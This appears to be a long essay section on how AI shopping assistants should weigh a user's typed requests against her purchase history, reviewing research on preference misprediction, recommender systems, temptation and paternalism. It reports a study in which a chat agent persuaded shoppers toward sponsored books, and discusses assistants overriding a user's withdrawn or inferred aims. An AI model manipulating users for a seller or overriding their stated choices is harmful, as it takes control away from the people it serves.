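In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (Lai, Buçinca and colleagues, 2026), behaviour again predicted people's choices better than their stated reasons did. Fifty people made 750 comparisons between pairs of emails, choosing which one they would rather have AI help with. Afterwards they ranked four possible reasons for their choices. On average they ranked urgency first, but it had no detectable effect on their choices, which depended mainly on how much effort the email would take to write.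 Rules weighted by people's stated reasons predicted 57.7% of choices, compared with 61.3% for rules weighted by their behaviour and 58.9% for rules that weighted all four reasons equally.

Lai and colleagues call this a complete inversion of preferences, which is too strong. People had ranked urgency and effort almost equally, with averages of 2.06 and 2.18 on a scale where 1 is most important. The behavioural weights also seem to come from the same comparisons they were used to predict, which would give them an advantage. Ellis and Huang also point out that ranking four reasons is a much narrower way of stating a preference than writing a prompt. The finding that people misjudge their own reasons is still plausible, so it seems wise to be careful with a shopper's explanation of why she buys something.

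### When the two sources disagree

A shopping assistant usually has some instructions from the user and some record of past choices. In the lottery experiment, Claude's prediction from the prompt differed from its prediction from the choices about a quarter of the time. Ellis and Huang then gave the model both sources and checked which prediction its answer matched in those cases. Claude Opus 4.5 followed the prompt 67% of the time, while GPT-5.4, tested on its own set of disagreements, did so 49% of the time.

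We can estimate which source was right more often when the two disagreed. Each question had two options, so whenever the predictions differed, exactly one was right. If choices scored about three percentage points higher overall and the two sources disagreed on 25% of questions, then within that 25%, choices were right on about 14% of all questions and prompts on about 11%. Claude leaned towards the prompts, so it favoured the source that was slightly less likely to be correct.

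By the same arithmetic, an agent that always knew which source to believe when the two disagreed would have scored about 85%, compared with 74% for choices alone. No real agent could score that high, because some of those 11 points are luck and people don't choose consistently. Even so, an agent would probably gain more by learning when to trust each source than by always relying on the same one.

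Ellis and Huang suggest that the models differ because of how their developers trained them. Anthropic trains Claude partly against a set of written principles, which Ellis and Huang think put more weight on a user's stated goals. OpenAI has relied on human feedback, in which people compare the model's answers and training favours the ones they prefer. This explanation is a conjecture, because the experiment didn't vary either model's training and the two models differ in many other ways. The OpenAI work that Ellis and Huang cite is also about training models to follow instructions, so it is an odd explanation for why OpenAI's model would follow them less.

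The difference matters to developers whatever its cause. A developer who gives a model both Ruth's request and her order history, without saying how to weigh them, accepts whatever weighting the model uses. That weighting could change when the developer switches models.

### Later choices as the standard

All of these percentages treat what people chose later as the right answer. Ruth, for example, asked for less sugar but had cola in 17 of her last 20 orders. If she carries on as before, an agent that always predicts cola will be right 85% of the time. An agent that follows her request will score badly, and will score worst if she is struggling to cut down and would be grateful for the help. Because the test assumes that people's choices reveal their preferences, it can't also show that a habit deserves to be followed.

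The assumption does little harm with lotteries. They aren't very tempting, and people are unlikely to regret choosing a 20% chance of $40 the way they might regret a second bag of crisps. The session took 27 minutes on average, so a diagnosis or a pay cut was unlikely to change what someone wanted partway through. Ellis and Huang say that present bias or a wish to look good would complicate the evaluation because people's true preferences may then be unclear.

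The participants also had a different purpose from Ruth's, because they were describing how they choose so that an agent could do the same. Ruth is asking for something to change, so her history is bound to be a poor guide to that part of the new basket.

Finally, the new lotteries were close variants of the old ones, which made past choices a better guide. Weekly grocery orders also tend to resemble earlier ones. But if Ruth wants to buy her first tent, a few sentences about where she plans to camp will be far more useful than 20 grocery orders.

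### Skill at giving instructions

If an assistant relies on what users say, those who are better at stating what they want will get better results. *Agentic Interactions* (Imas, Lee and Misra, 2025) tested this with negotiations over a used car. Participants wrote instructions for AI agents to haggle for them, both as buyer and as seller. The buyer could get a similar car from a dealer for $22,000 and the seller could trade the car in for $18,000, so the agents bargained over the $4,000 difference. Participants earned more if their agents got a larger share, and they could run as many practice negotiations as they liked.

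Everyone had the same goal, so differences in taste can't explain the differences in results. The results still varied at least as much as when people negotiated with each other directly. Personal characteristics such as gender and personality accounted for about 17% of the variation, even though the agents knew nothing about who had written their instructions. The content of the prompts accounted for about 63%. Imas and colleagues call the skill of instructing an agent "machine fluency", and found that better models made little difference.

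Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) seems to point the other way. Claude interviewed 69 of the company's employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, and agents then traded their real belongings without further human input. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no significant effect on what it sold or the prices it got, once the researchers accounted for the asking price. A stronger model, however, earned sellers $2.68 more for the same item and saved buyers $2.45, and people with the weaker model didn't seem to notice.

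The two results conflict less than they seem to, because Anthropic tested the effect of one instruction about style, while the car study compared whole strategies. The asking prices that sellers gave in the interview were also instructions, and they did affect what sellers earned. Claude's interviews may also have evened out differences in skill, since nobody had to write a prompt from scratch. If so, an assistant that asks a few good questions could help the users who are worst at giving instructions, though each question takes time.

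One employee's agent judged his taste so accurately from a short interview that it bought him a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. His purchase history would have shown that he didn't need another.

Order histories could similarly help people who find prompts hard to write. Ellis and Huang found that the advantage of choices over prompts was smaller among people who were more patient and more comfortable with AI. An assistant could also do what Claude did in the lottery experiment and write a description of the user's preferences from past orders. Ruth could then correct the description, which is much easier than writing one, and strike out the habits she wants to drop.

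### Preferences that form during the conversation

Users often don't have a preference to state yet. Someone buying hiking boots for the first time may have no view on how deep the tread should be, and asking about it won't help. Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026), in *Beyond expert users*, separate three kinds of product feature: those, such as price, on which shoppers can state a preference when asked, those they can judge only after seeing examples, and those they can judge only after an explanation.

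In a small study, 25 people imagined shopping for a sweater and answered questions about ten of its features. All of them asked for examples or an explanation at least once. They stated a preference 85% of the time after seeing examples and 75% of the time after an explanation. The features they needed help with varied from person to person.

The researchers then tested five AI models as shopping agents for simulated customers. Each customer was based on a real person's record, and the right answer was an item that person had actually bought or rated highly. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 received the customer's full preferences at the start, it found the item 94% of the time. When the customer began with only a few preferences and could develop more over five rounds of conversation, the agent and customer settled on the right item 28% of the time. No model got above 56% for any type of product in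 these conversations. The agents asked many questions and showed examples, but rarely explained anything.

Saracay and colleagues gave two of the weaker models access to each customer's past purchases or ratings, and accuracy fell for both, from an average of 36% to 24% for GPT-4.1 mini. The models also uncovered fewer of the customer's preferences in conversation, possibly because they relied on the history and explored less. Fuller descriptions of the example products raised GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy to 46%. Stronger models might make better use of a customer's history, and simulated customers may not behave like real ones.

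*DiscoverLLM* (2026) addresses the same problem, also using simulated users to train assistants to help people discover what they want. In both projects, the simulated user has fixed preferences for the assistant to uncover, but a real shopper's preferences may depend on which examples the assistant shows and what it says about them.

A retailer can use a shopping agent to influence what people say they want. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), people chose a book from a selection in which one title in five was sponsored. When a chat agent tried to persuade them to choose a sponsored book, 61% did, compared with about 22% of those who used an ordinary search page. If the agent had then asked them what they wanted, many would presumably have named the book it had promoted.

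A shopping assistant's recommendations can change what a user asks for, so not all requests are equally good evidence of what the user came for. If Ruth asks for less sugary food and the store's assistant promotes a sweetened yoghurt as a healthy choice, her next message may well ask for the yoghurt. The assistant should record which requests she made before it recommended anything and give those more weight.

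## What recommender systems show about following behaviour

Recommender systems are software that ranks products, films or posts for each user. For at least a decade, most have relied more on what users do than on what they say, so they offer a good deal of evidence about how an assistant that followed Ruth's habits would turn out.

A recommender can learn from *explicit feedback*, such as star ratings and survey answers, or from *implicit feedback*, such as clicks, viewing time and purchases. Typically it relies on revealed preference, using the records of many people to predict what each user will click or buy next and putting the most likely items at the top. Developers also rely on revealed preference when they choose between two versions of the software. They run an A/B test, showing each version to a random group of users and keeping the one that gets more clicks, viewing or sales.

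Developers have good reasons to rely on implicit feedback, since users produce it without effort and it predicts their later behaviour well. Following it can also benefit users. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) summarises a large field experiment by Donnelly and colleagues, in which personalised rankings gave consumers substantial gains over a list of bestsellers, though some gained much more than others. The experiment measured those gains as consumer surplus, which economists normally estimate from people's choices, so it probably can't show whether those choices were good.

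Ekstrand and Willemsen (2016), in *Behaviorism is Not Enough*, accepted that behaviour is valuable evidence but argued that developers were neglecting what users say. They cite an example from a 2014 conference talk by Neil Hunt. Netflix mainly measures success by whether people watch films, which doesn't distinguish users who get something out of the service from users who are addicted to it. When users say one thing and do another, Ekstrand and Willemsen see two possibilities. Users may not understand what they really want, in which case software that ignores what they say will still recommend well. Or they may be unhappy with their behaviour, in which case recommendations based on it will reinforce what they want to change.

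Past behaviour seems insufficient in some cases, such as when people want to eat healthier food. Morewedge (2024), in *Why Algorithm-Generated Recommendations Fall Short*, imagines a meal app that uses a customer's past orders to suggest pizza on Monday, a burger on Tuesday and fried chicken on Wednesday.

Ekstrand and Willemsen ran no experiment and give no test for telling their two possibilities apart. But they describe a useful design by Starke and colleagues. It is an energy-saving recommender that ranks measures by difficulty and suggests ones the user can manage. Ruth's assistant could similarly suggest one pack of cola instead of two before suggesting none.

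### A user in two minds

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) presents a mathematical model of someone scrolling through a feed. The model splits the user into an impulsive part, *system 1*, which reacts to whatever is on the screen, and a reflective part, *system 2*, which thinks ahead. If an item appeals to system 1, the user goes on to the next one without thinking. Otherwise, system 2 decides whether to leave.

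Four numbers determine what happens:

- v is the average value of an item to system 2 while the user is still getting something out of the session.
- W is what the user would gain by spending the same time on something else.
- q is the chance, after each item, that the user would still benefit from another.
- p is the chance that an item appeals to system 1 and so keeps the user going. Kleinberg and colleagues call this *moreishness*.

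While the user still benefits, they see 1/(1 − q) items on average and gain v − W from each. Once they have had enough, system 1 keeps them there for another p/(1 − p) items on average, and each of those costs them W. Over the whole session,

items seen = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

System 2 also decides whether to open the app in the first place, and it stays away if the net benefit would be negative.

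Let v be 2, W be 1, q be 0.75 and p be 0.5. On average, the user sees four items that each leave them 1 better off, then one that leaves them 1 worse off, for a net benefit of 3. The platform might then change the feed by finding more useful articles, so that people benefit for longer and q rises to 0.8, or by favouring clips that end on a cliffhanger, so that p rises to two-thirds.

| Feed | q | p | Items seen | Net benefit |
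|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.75 | 0.5 | 5 | 3 |
| More useful articles | 0.8 | 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| Some cliffhangers | 0.75 | 0.67 | 6 | 2 |
| Many cliffhangers | 0.75 | 0.8 | 8 | 0 |

Either change raises engagement from five items to six, but the user gains from the articles and loses from the cliffhangers. A developer who looked only at engagement would approve both.

With many cliffhangers, the user sees eight items and gets no net benefit from the visit. With any more, they quit, and engagement drops from eight items to none. Developers who kept adding cliffhangers would see usage climb steadily and then collapse without warning. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness varies, the feed with the most engagement always leaves the user with a net benefit of zero.

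Moreishness isn't always bad, since gripping content may also be better. Suppose v starts at 2 and rises by the same amount as p, with W and q as in the original feed. Raising p from 0 to 0.5 then increases engagement from four items to five and the net benefit from 4 to 5. Beyond 0.5, engagement keeps growing but the benefit shrinks, reaching zero when p is about 0.88 and the user sees between 11 and 12 items.

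### Harm without a bad motive

In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, a platform can harm its users even if its developers ignore profit and want only to benefit them. The developers can measure how many items people see but not how much good the items do, so they use the first as a measure of the second. They are like a party host who refills a nearly empty bowl of crisps when the guest who has been eating them was hoping somebody would take the bowl away.

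An assistant independent of the store could therefore make the same mistake. If its developers judged it by how closely its orders matched Ruth's old ones, it would rebuild her $118 basket even if nobody profited from the extra sales.

Engagement can also mislead when temptation plays no part. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of a long series of instructional videos where one short video would do. In a shop, someone who keeps replacing poor batteries buys more than someone who bought good ones, so a system that counts purchases will favour the poor batteries.

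But they also show that maximising engagement does little harm if nothing on offer is very moreish and everything has roughly the same value. Much of a weekly shop probably comes close to this. Ruth's assistant can repeat her orders for milk, rice and dish soap with little risk of indulging her impulses.

Developers can look for signs of which situation they are in. They can survey users and check whether satisfaction rises or falls as sessions get longer. They can check whether fewer people visit but stay longer, which would suggest moreish content. They can also insert a break, after which users who still benefit will carry on and those who were only hooked will tend to leave.

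A longer list gives system 2 more to choose from, but it is also more likely to include something that tempts system 1. If each product has a 10% chance of tempting the shopper, a list of three will contain at least one temptation 27% of the time, and a list of ten 65% of the time.

Kleinberg and colleagues don't test their theory on data from a real platform. They assume that system 2's preferences are the user's actual ones, and they leave out habits that grow stronger with use. But their main result needs few assumptions. As long as some engagement is impulsive and the platform can't tell which, more engagement may mean either more benefit or less.

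Lerman (2026), in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, argues that the errors will tend to favour quick emotional reactions over considered judgements. Software trained to predict behaviour will pick up these reactions disproportionately because they are more frequent and more consistent, and so easier to predict. This seems plausible for feeds but less obvious for groceries, where the easiest purchases to predict are often dull ones like milk.

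### Why worthy recommendations can fail

Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2024) explain in *Recommendation and Temptation* why the obvious alternative to following behaviour, recommending whatever is best for the user, often fails. One of them chose the nearly four-hour *Lawrence of Arabia* as their first DVD from Netflix, sent it back unwatched four months later, and eventually watched it on a 15-hour flight.

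In their model, every option has some *enrichment*, which is what the user gets out of it, and some *temptation*, which is its immediate appeal. The user picks the option with the highest weighted average of the two. The user can also always do something off the platform instead.

Suppose Ruth gives the two equal weight when she chooses dinner, and can always order a burger from the place across the road.

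| Dinner | Enrichment | Temptation | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lentil soup | 8 | 1 | 4.5 |
| Ready-made curry | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Burger from across the road | 2 | 9 | 5.5 |

If the assistant suggests only the soup, Ruth orders the burger and gets 2 units of enrichment. If it suggests the curry, she takes it and gets 6. But when the burger place is closed and her only alternative is toast, which scores 3 on both counts, she would eat the soup and get 8. Suggesting the curry as well would then leave her worse off. The best suggestion depends on what she would do otherwise, which a grocery assistant mostly can't see.

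Anwar and colleagues prove that the best strategy is to recommend, each time, the item with the highest expected enrichment after accounting for the user's alternatives. The proof assumes that the platform knows almost everything about its users. In practice, they estimate enrichment and temptation by comparing people's ratings with their choices, assuming that people give enrichment more weight when they rate an item than when they choose it. In simulations and on a well-known set of film ratings, this worked better than relying on choices or recommending only the most enriching items. The model also removes each item after the user has consumed it, so it suits films better than products people buy repeatedly, such as milk.

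### Recommendations for an ideal self

An *ideal preference* is what a person would like to want or choose, as opposed to what they are drawn to. *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* (Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues, 2023) tested the effects of basing recommendations on ideal preferences instead of actual ones.

Researchers asked 898 people how much they actually wanted to read each of 52 news articles, and how much they would ideally want to. They then trained models to predict both answers from how inclined a person was to read other articles now or save them for later. The models could therefore estimate a new user's ideals without the user having to state them.

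In the main experiment, 6,488 new participants reacted to 42 articles and then received one recommendation from the remaining ten. They got either the article that the models predicted they would most actually want to read, the one they would most ideally want to read, or a random one. The main comparison covers the 2,504 participants whose actual and ideal recommendations differed, which is just under 60% of those who got a personalised recommendation if the three groups were about the same size.

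| Outcome (average on a seven-point scale, except the first row) | Actual preference | Ideal preference |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read the article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off for reading it | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt their time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Thought the company had their interests at heart | 3.43 | 4.00 |
| Would use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 |

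People who got the ideal recommendation also said they would pay about 19% more per month for the service. Both kinds of personalised recommendation beat the random one on every measure.

The experiment is good evidence that people can enjoy one thing more and still think another did them more good. If the company had used an A/B test that counted clicks, it would have chosen the actual-preference version and never learned that users valued the other one more.

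The study is weaker evidence for the claim in its title, that ideal recommendations leave people better off. Apart from the decision to read the article, the outcomes are self-reports from a single session. Nobody had to pay for the service or come back the next week. The software for ideal preferences was more likely to recommend personal finance tips, for example, and less likely to recommend a paternity scandal. Some participants may have said the finance tips did them good because such tips are supposed to. Even the articles recommended for ideal preferences scored slightly below the middle of the scale for leaving people better off.

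Everyone also had to read the recommended article, whether or not they had chosen it. This keeps the comparison fair, because otherwise only the people most interested in the worthy articles would have read them. But in ordinary use, a recommendation doesn't help the 60% who would skip the article.

People may also choose higher-quality things for somebody else than for themselves. For *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) interviewed 20 Americans aged 19 to 24 who said they wanted high-quality news but engaged with low-quality posts. They chose better sources when they built a feed for an imagined person. The researchers deliberately excluded people whose engagement matched their stated preferences, so the study can't show how common the gap is.

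Lost enjoyment should count for more with food than with news. An article that someone ought to have liked but didn't wastes a few minutes, but a week of dinners that Ruth ideally wants and doesn't enjoy would leave her noticeably worse off, and she may not eat them.

### The work of steering

Users who dislike what an algorithm has learned about them can try to teach it something else. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) works out how much foresight this takes. It describes a listener who wants calm music while working but is also a fan of a singer whose songs distract her. The music service maximises listening time, and she listens for longer when it plays the singer. If she skips those songs, she gives up some pleasure now to get better recommendations later.

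Suppose a calm track is worth 10 to her while she works and one of the singer's songs is worth 8. In the hardest case, so many other users love the singer that a little reluctance from her doesn't change what the algorithm plays. Skipping then benefits her only if she looks more than 10/(10 − 8) = 5 recommendations ahead. If the singer's songs are worth 9, she has to look more than 10 ahead. A less patient user doesn't skip the songs, and the algorithm keeps playing them.

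Shirali then adds a button that users can press, with a little effort, to show disinterest. If pressing it takes her 1 unit of effort and the singer keeps her listening twice as long as calm music does, the requirement falls from five recommendations to 3.5. The button helps because she no longer has to express everything through what she listens to.

Real controls don't always work this well. In *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested TikTok with automated accounts that watched videos about cooking, fitness or sports betting. They copied each account's history onto new accounts, then had some of these skip videos on the topic and others mark them "Not Interested". Both methods reduced the number of videos shown on the topic, and "Not Interested" usually worked better. However, TikTok hides that button in the share menu or behind a long press. When the accounts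 stopped skipping or marking the videos and began watching them again, the topic often dominated their feeds, more so for cooking and fitness than for betting.

Kaplan and colleagues call this a relapse. It could also be a reasonable response to someone who has regained an interest in cooking. TikTok can't distinguish the two cases, because "Not Interested" applies to a video and doesn't record whether the user means it as a lasting rule.

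Many users won't steer their recommendations unless something prompts them. *Compass* (Barua, Wang and Zhang, 2026) gave 15 people a browser extension for YouTube Shorts that let them describe what they wanted to see. For some of them, it also asked brief questions as they scrolled, suggested new preferences and kept adjusting the feed. Over ten days, people with this help refined their preferences 11.5 times on average, compared with 0.14 times for those without it. Videos they wanted to see made up 49% of their feeds, compared with 20% for the other group. The sample is very small, but the difference in how often people refined their preferences is large, and those who received prompts rated the system just as easy to use.

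*CLEAR* (Guo, Mirghaderi and colleagues, 2026) describes a Meta system on Instagram and Facebook that shows users a list of their inferred interests in plain words and lets them add or remove entries. The system stores these edits separately from its own inferences, and an edit takes precedence until the user changes it. On the day users added interests, the average user got a matching video for about 80% of them. In a randomised test, switching off the parts of the system that act on added interests cut the share matched that day by 33.5 percentage points, so the list changes what people see.

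Users judged about 88.5% of the displayed interests accurate. The most common reason for rejecting one was that they had viewed the content without being interested in it (41% of rejections), and another 29% of rejections were for passing interests. A shopping history must contain similar entries, such as a birthday present or the ingredients for one dinner party.

Guo and colleagues also found that people liked 11.6% of the videos that matched their declared interests and 9.9% of the others, but spent 10% less time on the matching ones. Khambatta and colleagues got a similar result with news. The video comparison wasn't randomised, though, so some of the difference may come from the kinds of topics people declare. A company that cared only about viewing time would have a reason to let the list of declared interests lose influence without telling users.

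People's stated preferences are incomplete in any case. *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (2026) compares the stated interests of 698 news readers with what they clicked. For 77% of the readers, the category they read most was among their stated interests, but random matching would have given between 55% and 62%. Stated interests also missed much of the range of what people read. Similarly, Ruth's request for less sugar doesn't determine most of what goes in her basket.

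### What carries over to shopping

A feed moves on to the next item by default, whereas a shop usually makes the customer stop and pay. In the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, the checkout is a break in which system 2 can decide whether to continue. A purchase is therefore better evidence than a view of what someone wants, especially if they ordered days before delivery. Automatic purchases remove that break, as autoplay does in a video feed.

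Mistakes also matter more when shoppers pay for them. An unwanted video wastes a few seconds, but Ruth's two packs of cola cost $16 a week. A store that measures its assistant by spending per order has the same problem as a platform that measures viewing time. Its sales figures would look the same whether Ruth spent an extra $10 on fish the assistant found and she loves or on cookies it suggested just before she paid. To tell the difference, the store would need to ask her later if she was glad she bought the food, or see whether she keeps buying the fish and stops buying the cookies once the suggestions stop.

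Returns give shops a signal that content feeds lack. A returned jacket can show that the customer regrets buying it, but people also return things because they don't fit or arrive broken. An assistant can learn from a return if it asks for the reason. It shouldn't treat a lack of returns as satisfaction, especially with groceries, because shoppers who regret buying food have usually eaten it.

The biggest difference between recommender systems and shopping assistants is that shoppers can give assistants instructions in words. The music listener in Shirali's model has to plan several songs ahead because she can do almost nothing but skip. Ruth can type that she wants less sugar, and she shouldn't have to refuse cola for five weeks before the assistant acts on that request. Her weekly order is also short enough to read, so she can check whether the assistant followed her request, which is almost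 impossible with a feed of hundreds of videos.

Even so, the work on feeds suggests that an instruction will lose its effect over time unless developers protect it. Storing edits separately from inferences, as Meta does, would stop next month's orders from gradually cancelling Ruth's request. The prompts in Compass suggest that the assistant should also bring the request up from time to time, since she probably won't revisit a settings page. When it shows her the basket, it could mention that the request is still in force and how it affected this week's order.

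Developers also need to track how their own interventions affect the data. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a large field experiment in which a platform's temporary campaign for a good cause made the platform more engaging, because the recommender learned from users' responses to it. If Ruth's store promotes sugar-free drinks for a month, her orders from that month partly reflect the promotion. An assistant that treats them as a change in her taste may keep sending her drinks she bought only because they were at the top of the page.

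A habit can also persist because the person has never tried the alternatives. *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried* (2026) uses an economic model to show that some patterns of past consumption reveal what people like, while others sustain a mistaken belief or prevent learning altogether. If Ruth has bought the same sweetened cereal every week, her history shows that she tolerates it, but not whether she would prefer the plain muesli beside it.

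## Whether the assistant may side with a person's aims against their habits

Suppose Ruth's assistant has good reason to think that she means her request for less sugar, but also that she will keep buying cola if nothing changes. Its developers have to decide whether it should fill her basket according to her aim or her habit. That depends on what makes Ruth better off and who gets to judge that. Economists have proposed several standards, which differ most for people whose choices conflict.

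### Purchases as the authority

The traditional view in economics is that Ruth's choices show what she prefers (known as revealed preference) and that she is better off when she gets what she prefers. On this view, an assistant that leaves out the cola makes her worse off.

There is a good case for following people's habitual choices. Spending money gives people a reason to choose carefully, and outsiders who think they know better are often guessing. *Brave New Nudge*, an essay from the Cosmos Institute, which funds and trains AI developers, quotes John Stuart Mill's argument that such outsiders rely on "general presumptions" about people. The same is true of a developer deciding whether a shopper they have never met should buy cola.

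But people sometimes buy the wrong thing by any reasonable standard. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, give the example of energy companies that sell the same product at different tariffs. Customers often fail to pick the cheapest, and it seems safe to call that a mistake. If two sellers offer Ruth the same bag of rice, her assistant can likewise buy the cheaper one without any theory of her welfare. It can't choose between her usual bread and the cheaper store brand on price alone, because she may prefer the taste of her usual bread. Nor can it use price to decide whether cola or sparkling water is better for her.

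Choices can also depend on things that shouldn't matter. Infante and colleagues describe an experiment in which some students chose between a coffee mug and various sums of money, while others were given the mug and asked what they would sell it for. Both groups could leave with either the mug or the money, but the median valuation was $3.12 in the first group and $7.12 in the second. Neither figure is obviously the right one. An assistant told to follow Ruth's choices therefore needs to be told which choices, and her typed request for less sugar was a choice too.

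### What Ruth would choose at her best

Another standard comes from Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularised the *nudge*, a way of steering people without removing any options. They imagine a cafeteria whose customers tend to take whatever food is displayed prominently. The director can't simply defer to the customers' preferences, because those depend on the display. Thaler and Sunstein say she should try to make customers better off "as judged by themselves".

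Infante and colleagues take this to mean what the customers would choose if they had full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. The philosopher Daniel Hausman uses the term *preference purification* for the attempt to work out such corrected preferences.

This standard seems to favour Ruth's request if the cola is a lapse, since with complete self-control she would presumably buy less of it. If the cola is for her son, or if she has thought about it and decided that she enjoys it enough to keep buying it, more self-control would not change how much she buys.

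Infante and colleagues argue that better information about Ruth wouldn't necessarily solve the problem. They imagine Joe, who picks whichever of cake or fruit is at the front of the counter, and SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but perfect information, reasoning and self-control. SuperReasoner knows what the fruit would do for his health and how much he would enjoy the cake. If those facts don't determine how much enjoyment is worth giving up for his health, he has no preference between the two, and he makes no error by taking whichever is at the front. So correcting all of Joe's mistakes may still leave choices that depend on the display.

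In their view, behavioural economists who expect a consistent set of preferences to emerge are picturing an *inner rational agent* trapped inside a faulty psychological shell, and this picture has no psychological basis. Nothing guarantees that the reflective system 2, which some economists might identify with the inner agent, produces consistent preferences. It may have evolved to help system 1 with difficult problems, rather than to make every decision on its own.

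Even after thinking it over carefully, Ruth might know that cola is bad for her and that she looks forward to it all afternoon, and still have no settled view about how much to drink. An assistant that claimed to know what "the real Ruth" wanted would be making up part of the answer.

### Replies to the objection

Hausman's defence starts from the idea that preferences are judgements based on everything a person thinks is relevant. Satisfying them isn't the same as being well off, but they are usually good evidence of what would benefit the person. Inattention, inertia or addiction makes them worse evidence, so an analyst should try to reduce the influence of such flaws. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) acknowledge in their reply, *On the Econ within*, that Hausman doesn't fully endorse the approach they criticise. He makes only the weaker claim that some of Ruth's choices are better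 evidence than others of what would benefit her, which is hard to deny.

*The Econ within or the Econ above* defends purification by distinguishing procedural rationality, which concerns how a person reasons, from structural rationality, which concerns whether their attitudes fit together. Structural rationality doesn't require an inner agent who reasons perfectly. On this account, an assistant could notice that Ruth's aim of eating less sugar fits badly with her weekly cola without claiming to know what a wiser Ruth would think. But the misfit alone doesn't show which she should give up.

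Infante and colleagues discuss a doctor who has to treat an unconscious patient whose earlier answers about treatment were inconsistent. They concede that the doctor may reasonably make those answers consistent enough to act on, as long as nobody claims that the result was the patient's true preference all along. They call this *regularisation*. A shopping assistant also has to act on inconsistent preferences, but unlike the doctor, it can show the user the revised version and let them correct it.

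The objection is much stronger against an assistant that infers Ruth's true wishes than against one that follows her request. She typed the request, so the assistant can read it without a theory of her inner self.

### Choices that agree, and choices left open

The economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel try to avoid guessing at hidden preferences. Infante and colleagues explain that Bernheim and Rangel separate what a person chooses from the conditions in which she chooses it, such as how the shop displays the goods, and count a preference only if it stays the same when those conditions change.

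If Ruth buys the same milk online, in the shop, well in advance and in a hurry, her assistant can safely keep buying it. If she leaves cola out of her advance orders but picks it up at the corner shop, the rule doesn't rank buying cola against going without it, and Bernheim and Rangel would have the planner "live with whatever ambiguity remains". Infante and colleagues find this rather unhelpful. The rule is more helpful for groceries than they suggest, because most of a weekly basket probably isn't in dispute.

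Bernheim and Rangel therefore suggest discarding choices made when the person's ability to pay attention, process information or carry out a plan was impaired. If the assistant discards the choice to buy the bottle from the corner shop, the remaining choices favor water. But someone has to decide when the person was impaired, and that can be difficult even for choices made well in advance.

Infante and colleagues describe a field experiment by Read and van Leeuwen in which workers chose a snack to be delivered a week later. Those who chose in the late afternoon, when most were probably hungrier, were more likely to pick something unhealthy than those who chose after lunch, regardless of what time the snack would arrive. We could discard the afternoon choices because hunger distorts judgement, or the lunchtime choices because people who have just eaten forget what hunger is like. Sadoff and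 colleagues faced the same difficulty when their measures of harm disagreed.

Robert Sugden, one of the three critics of the inner rational agent, would not rank Ruth's preferences. Under his *opportunity criterion*, we respect people's choices without referring to the preferences behind them, even if those preferences are inconsistent. Collins, in *Robert Sugden's The Community of Advantage*, explains that Sugden wants to replace the utilitarian basis of economics with a contractarian one, which broadly means asking what arrangements each person could agree to. Infante and colleagues add that we can see public officials as citizens' agents. Citizens who know that their choices vary with the context may still want their agents to respect those choices.

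Keeping a person's options open is close to how most people would want a shopping assistant to treat them. Ruth's assistant would keep both cola and water easy to find and buy whichever she asked for. This approach is less useful when she hasn't asked for either, because it doesn't determine which one to buy. It also fits awkwardly with letting Ruth commit herself, since a lock on crisps removes an option at her own request.

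*Preference purification in behavioural welfare economics* traces the disagreement to different starting assumptions. Some economists assume that the preferences that matter for welfare don't vary with context, and others that the consumer is sovereign. More data about Ruth's shopping won't settle which assumption is right. A developer can avoid much of the dispute by asking what Ruth has authorised the assistant to do.

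### Where paternalism begins

Paternalism means overriding or steering a person's choice for their own good without their authorisation. By that definition, an assistant isn't paternalistic when it carries out an aim Ruth has stated, even if the result goes against 17 of her last 20 orders. It is paternalistic if it acts on an aim it has only inferred or enforces one she has withdrawn.

| What Ruth has said | What the assistant does | Paternalism? |
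|---|---|---|
| She wants less sugary food | Replaces the cola with water | No, she asked for this |
| Nothing about sugar, but she has been looking up recipes for diabetics | Replaces the cola with water | Yes, even if it guessed right |
| The same | Asks if she would like some lower-sugar options | No, she still decides |
| She has deleted her low-sugar setting | Keeps replacing the cola for the sake of her health | Yes |
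| "Don't let me add crisps after Monday, even if I ask" | Won't add crisps on Wednesday | No, as long as she can cancel the setting |
| Nothing about yoghurt | Lists a sweetened yoghurt first because the store earns more on it | No, but only because this isn't for her good |

An inferred aim may be better supported than a voiced one. Someone who spends months comparing sugar content has probably given better evidence of caring about it than someone who mentioned it once in passing. But strong evidence of an aim doesn't give the assistant authority to act on it, just as a friend who knows what someone would like for dinner may still have no business ordering it on that person's card.

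The assistant can also ask people to confirm an aim it has inferred. But people often don't want to choose, and Sunstein (2017) argues in *Forcing People to Choose Is Paternalistic* that making them choose anyway overrides their wishes. A question that Ruth can ignore avoids most of this problem.

It can be hard to tell when Ruth has withdrawn an aim. Suppose she types "forget the sugar thing" on Friday evening. Unless she said in advance how to treat messages like this, the assistant should take her at her word. If it decided instead that she was only tempted and that the real Ruth wanted the setting kept, it would again be serving an inner rational agent. Wrongly obeying her would leave her with some extra cola and a setting she can restore on Monday, which is less serious than wrongly ignoring her and taking away her control over her own groceries.

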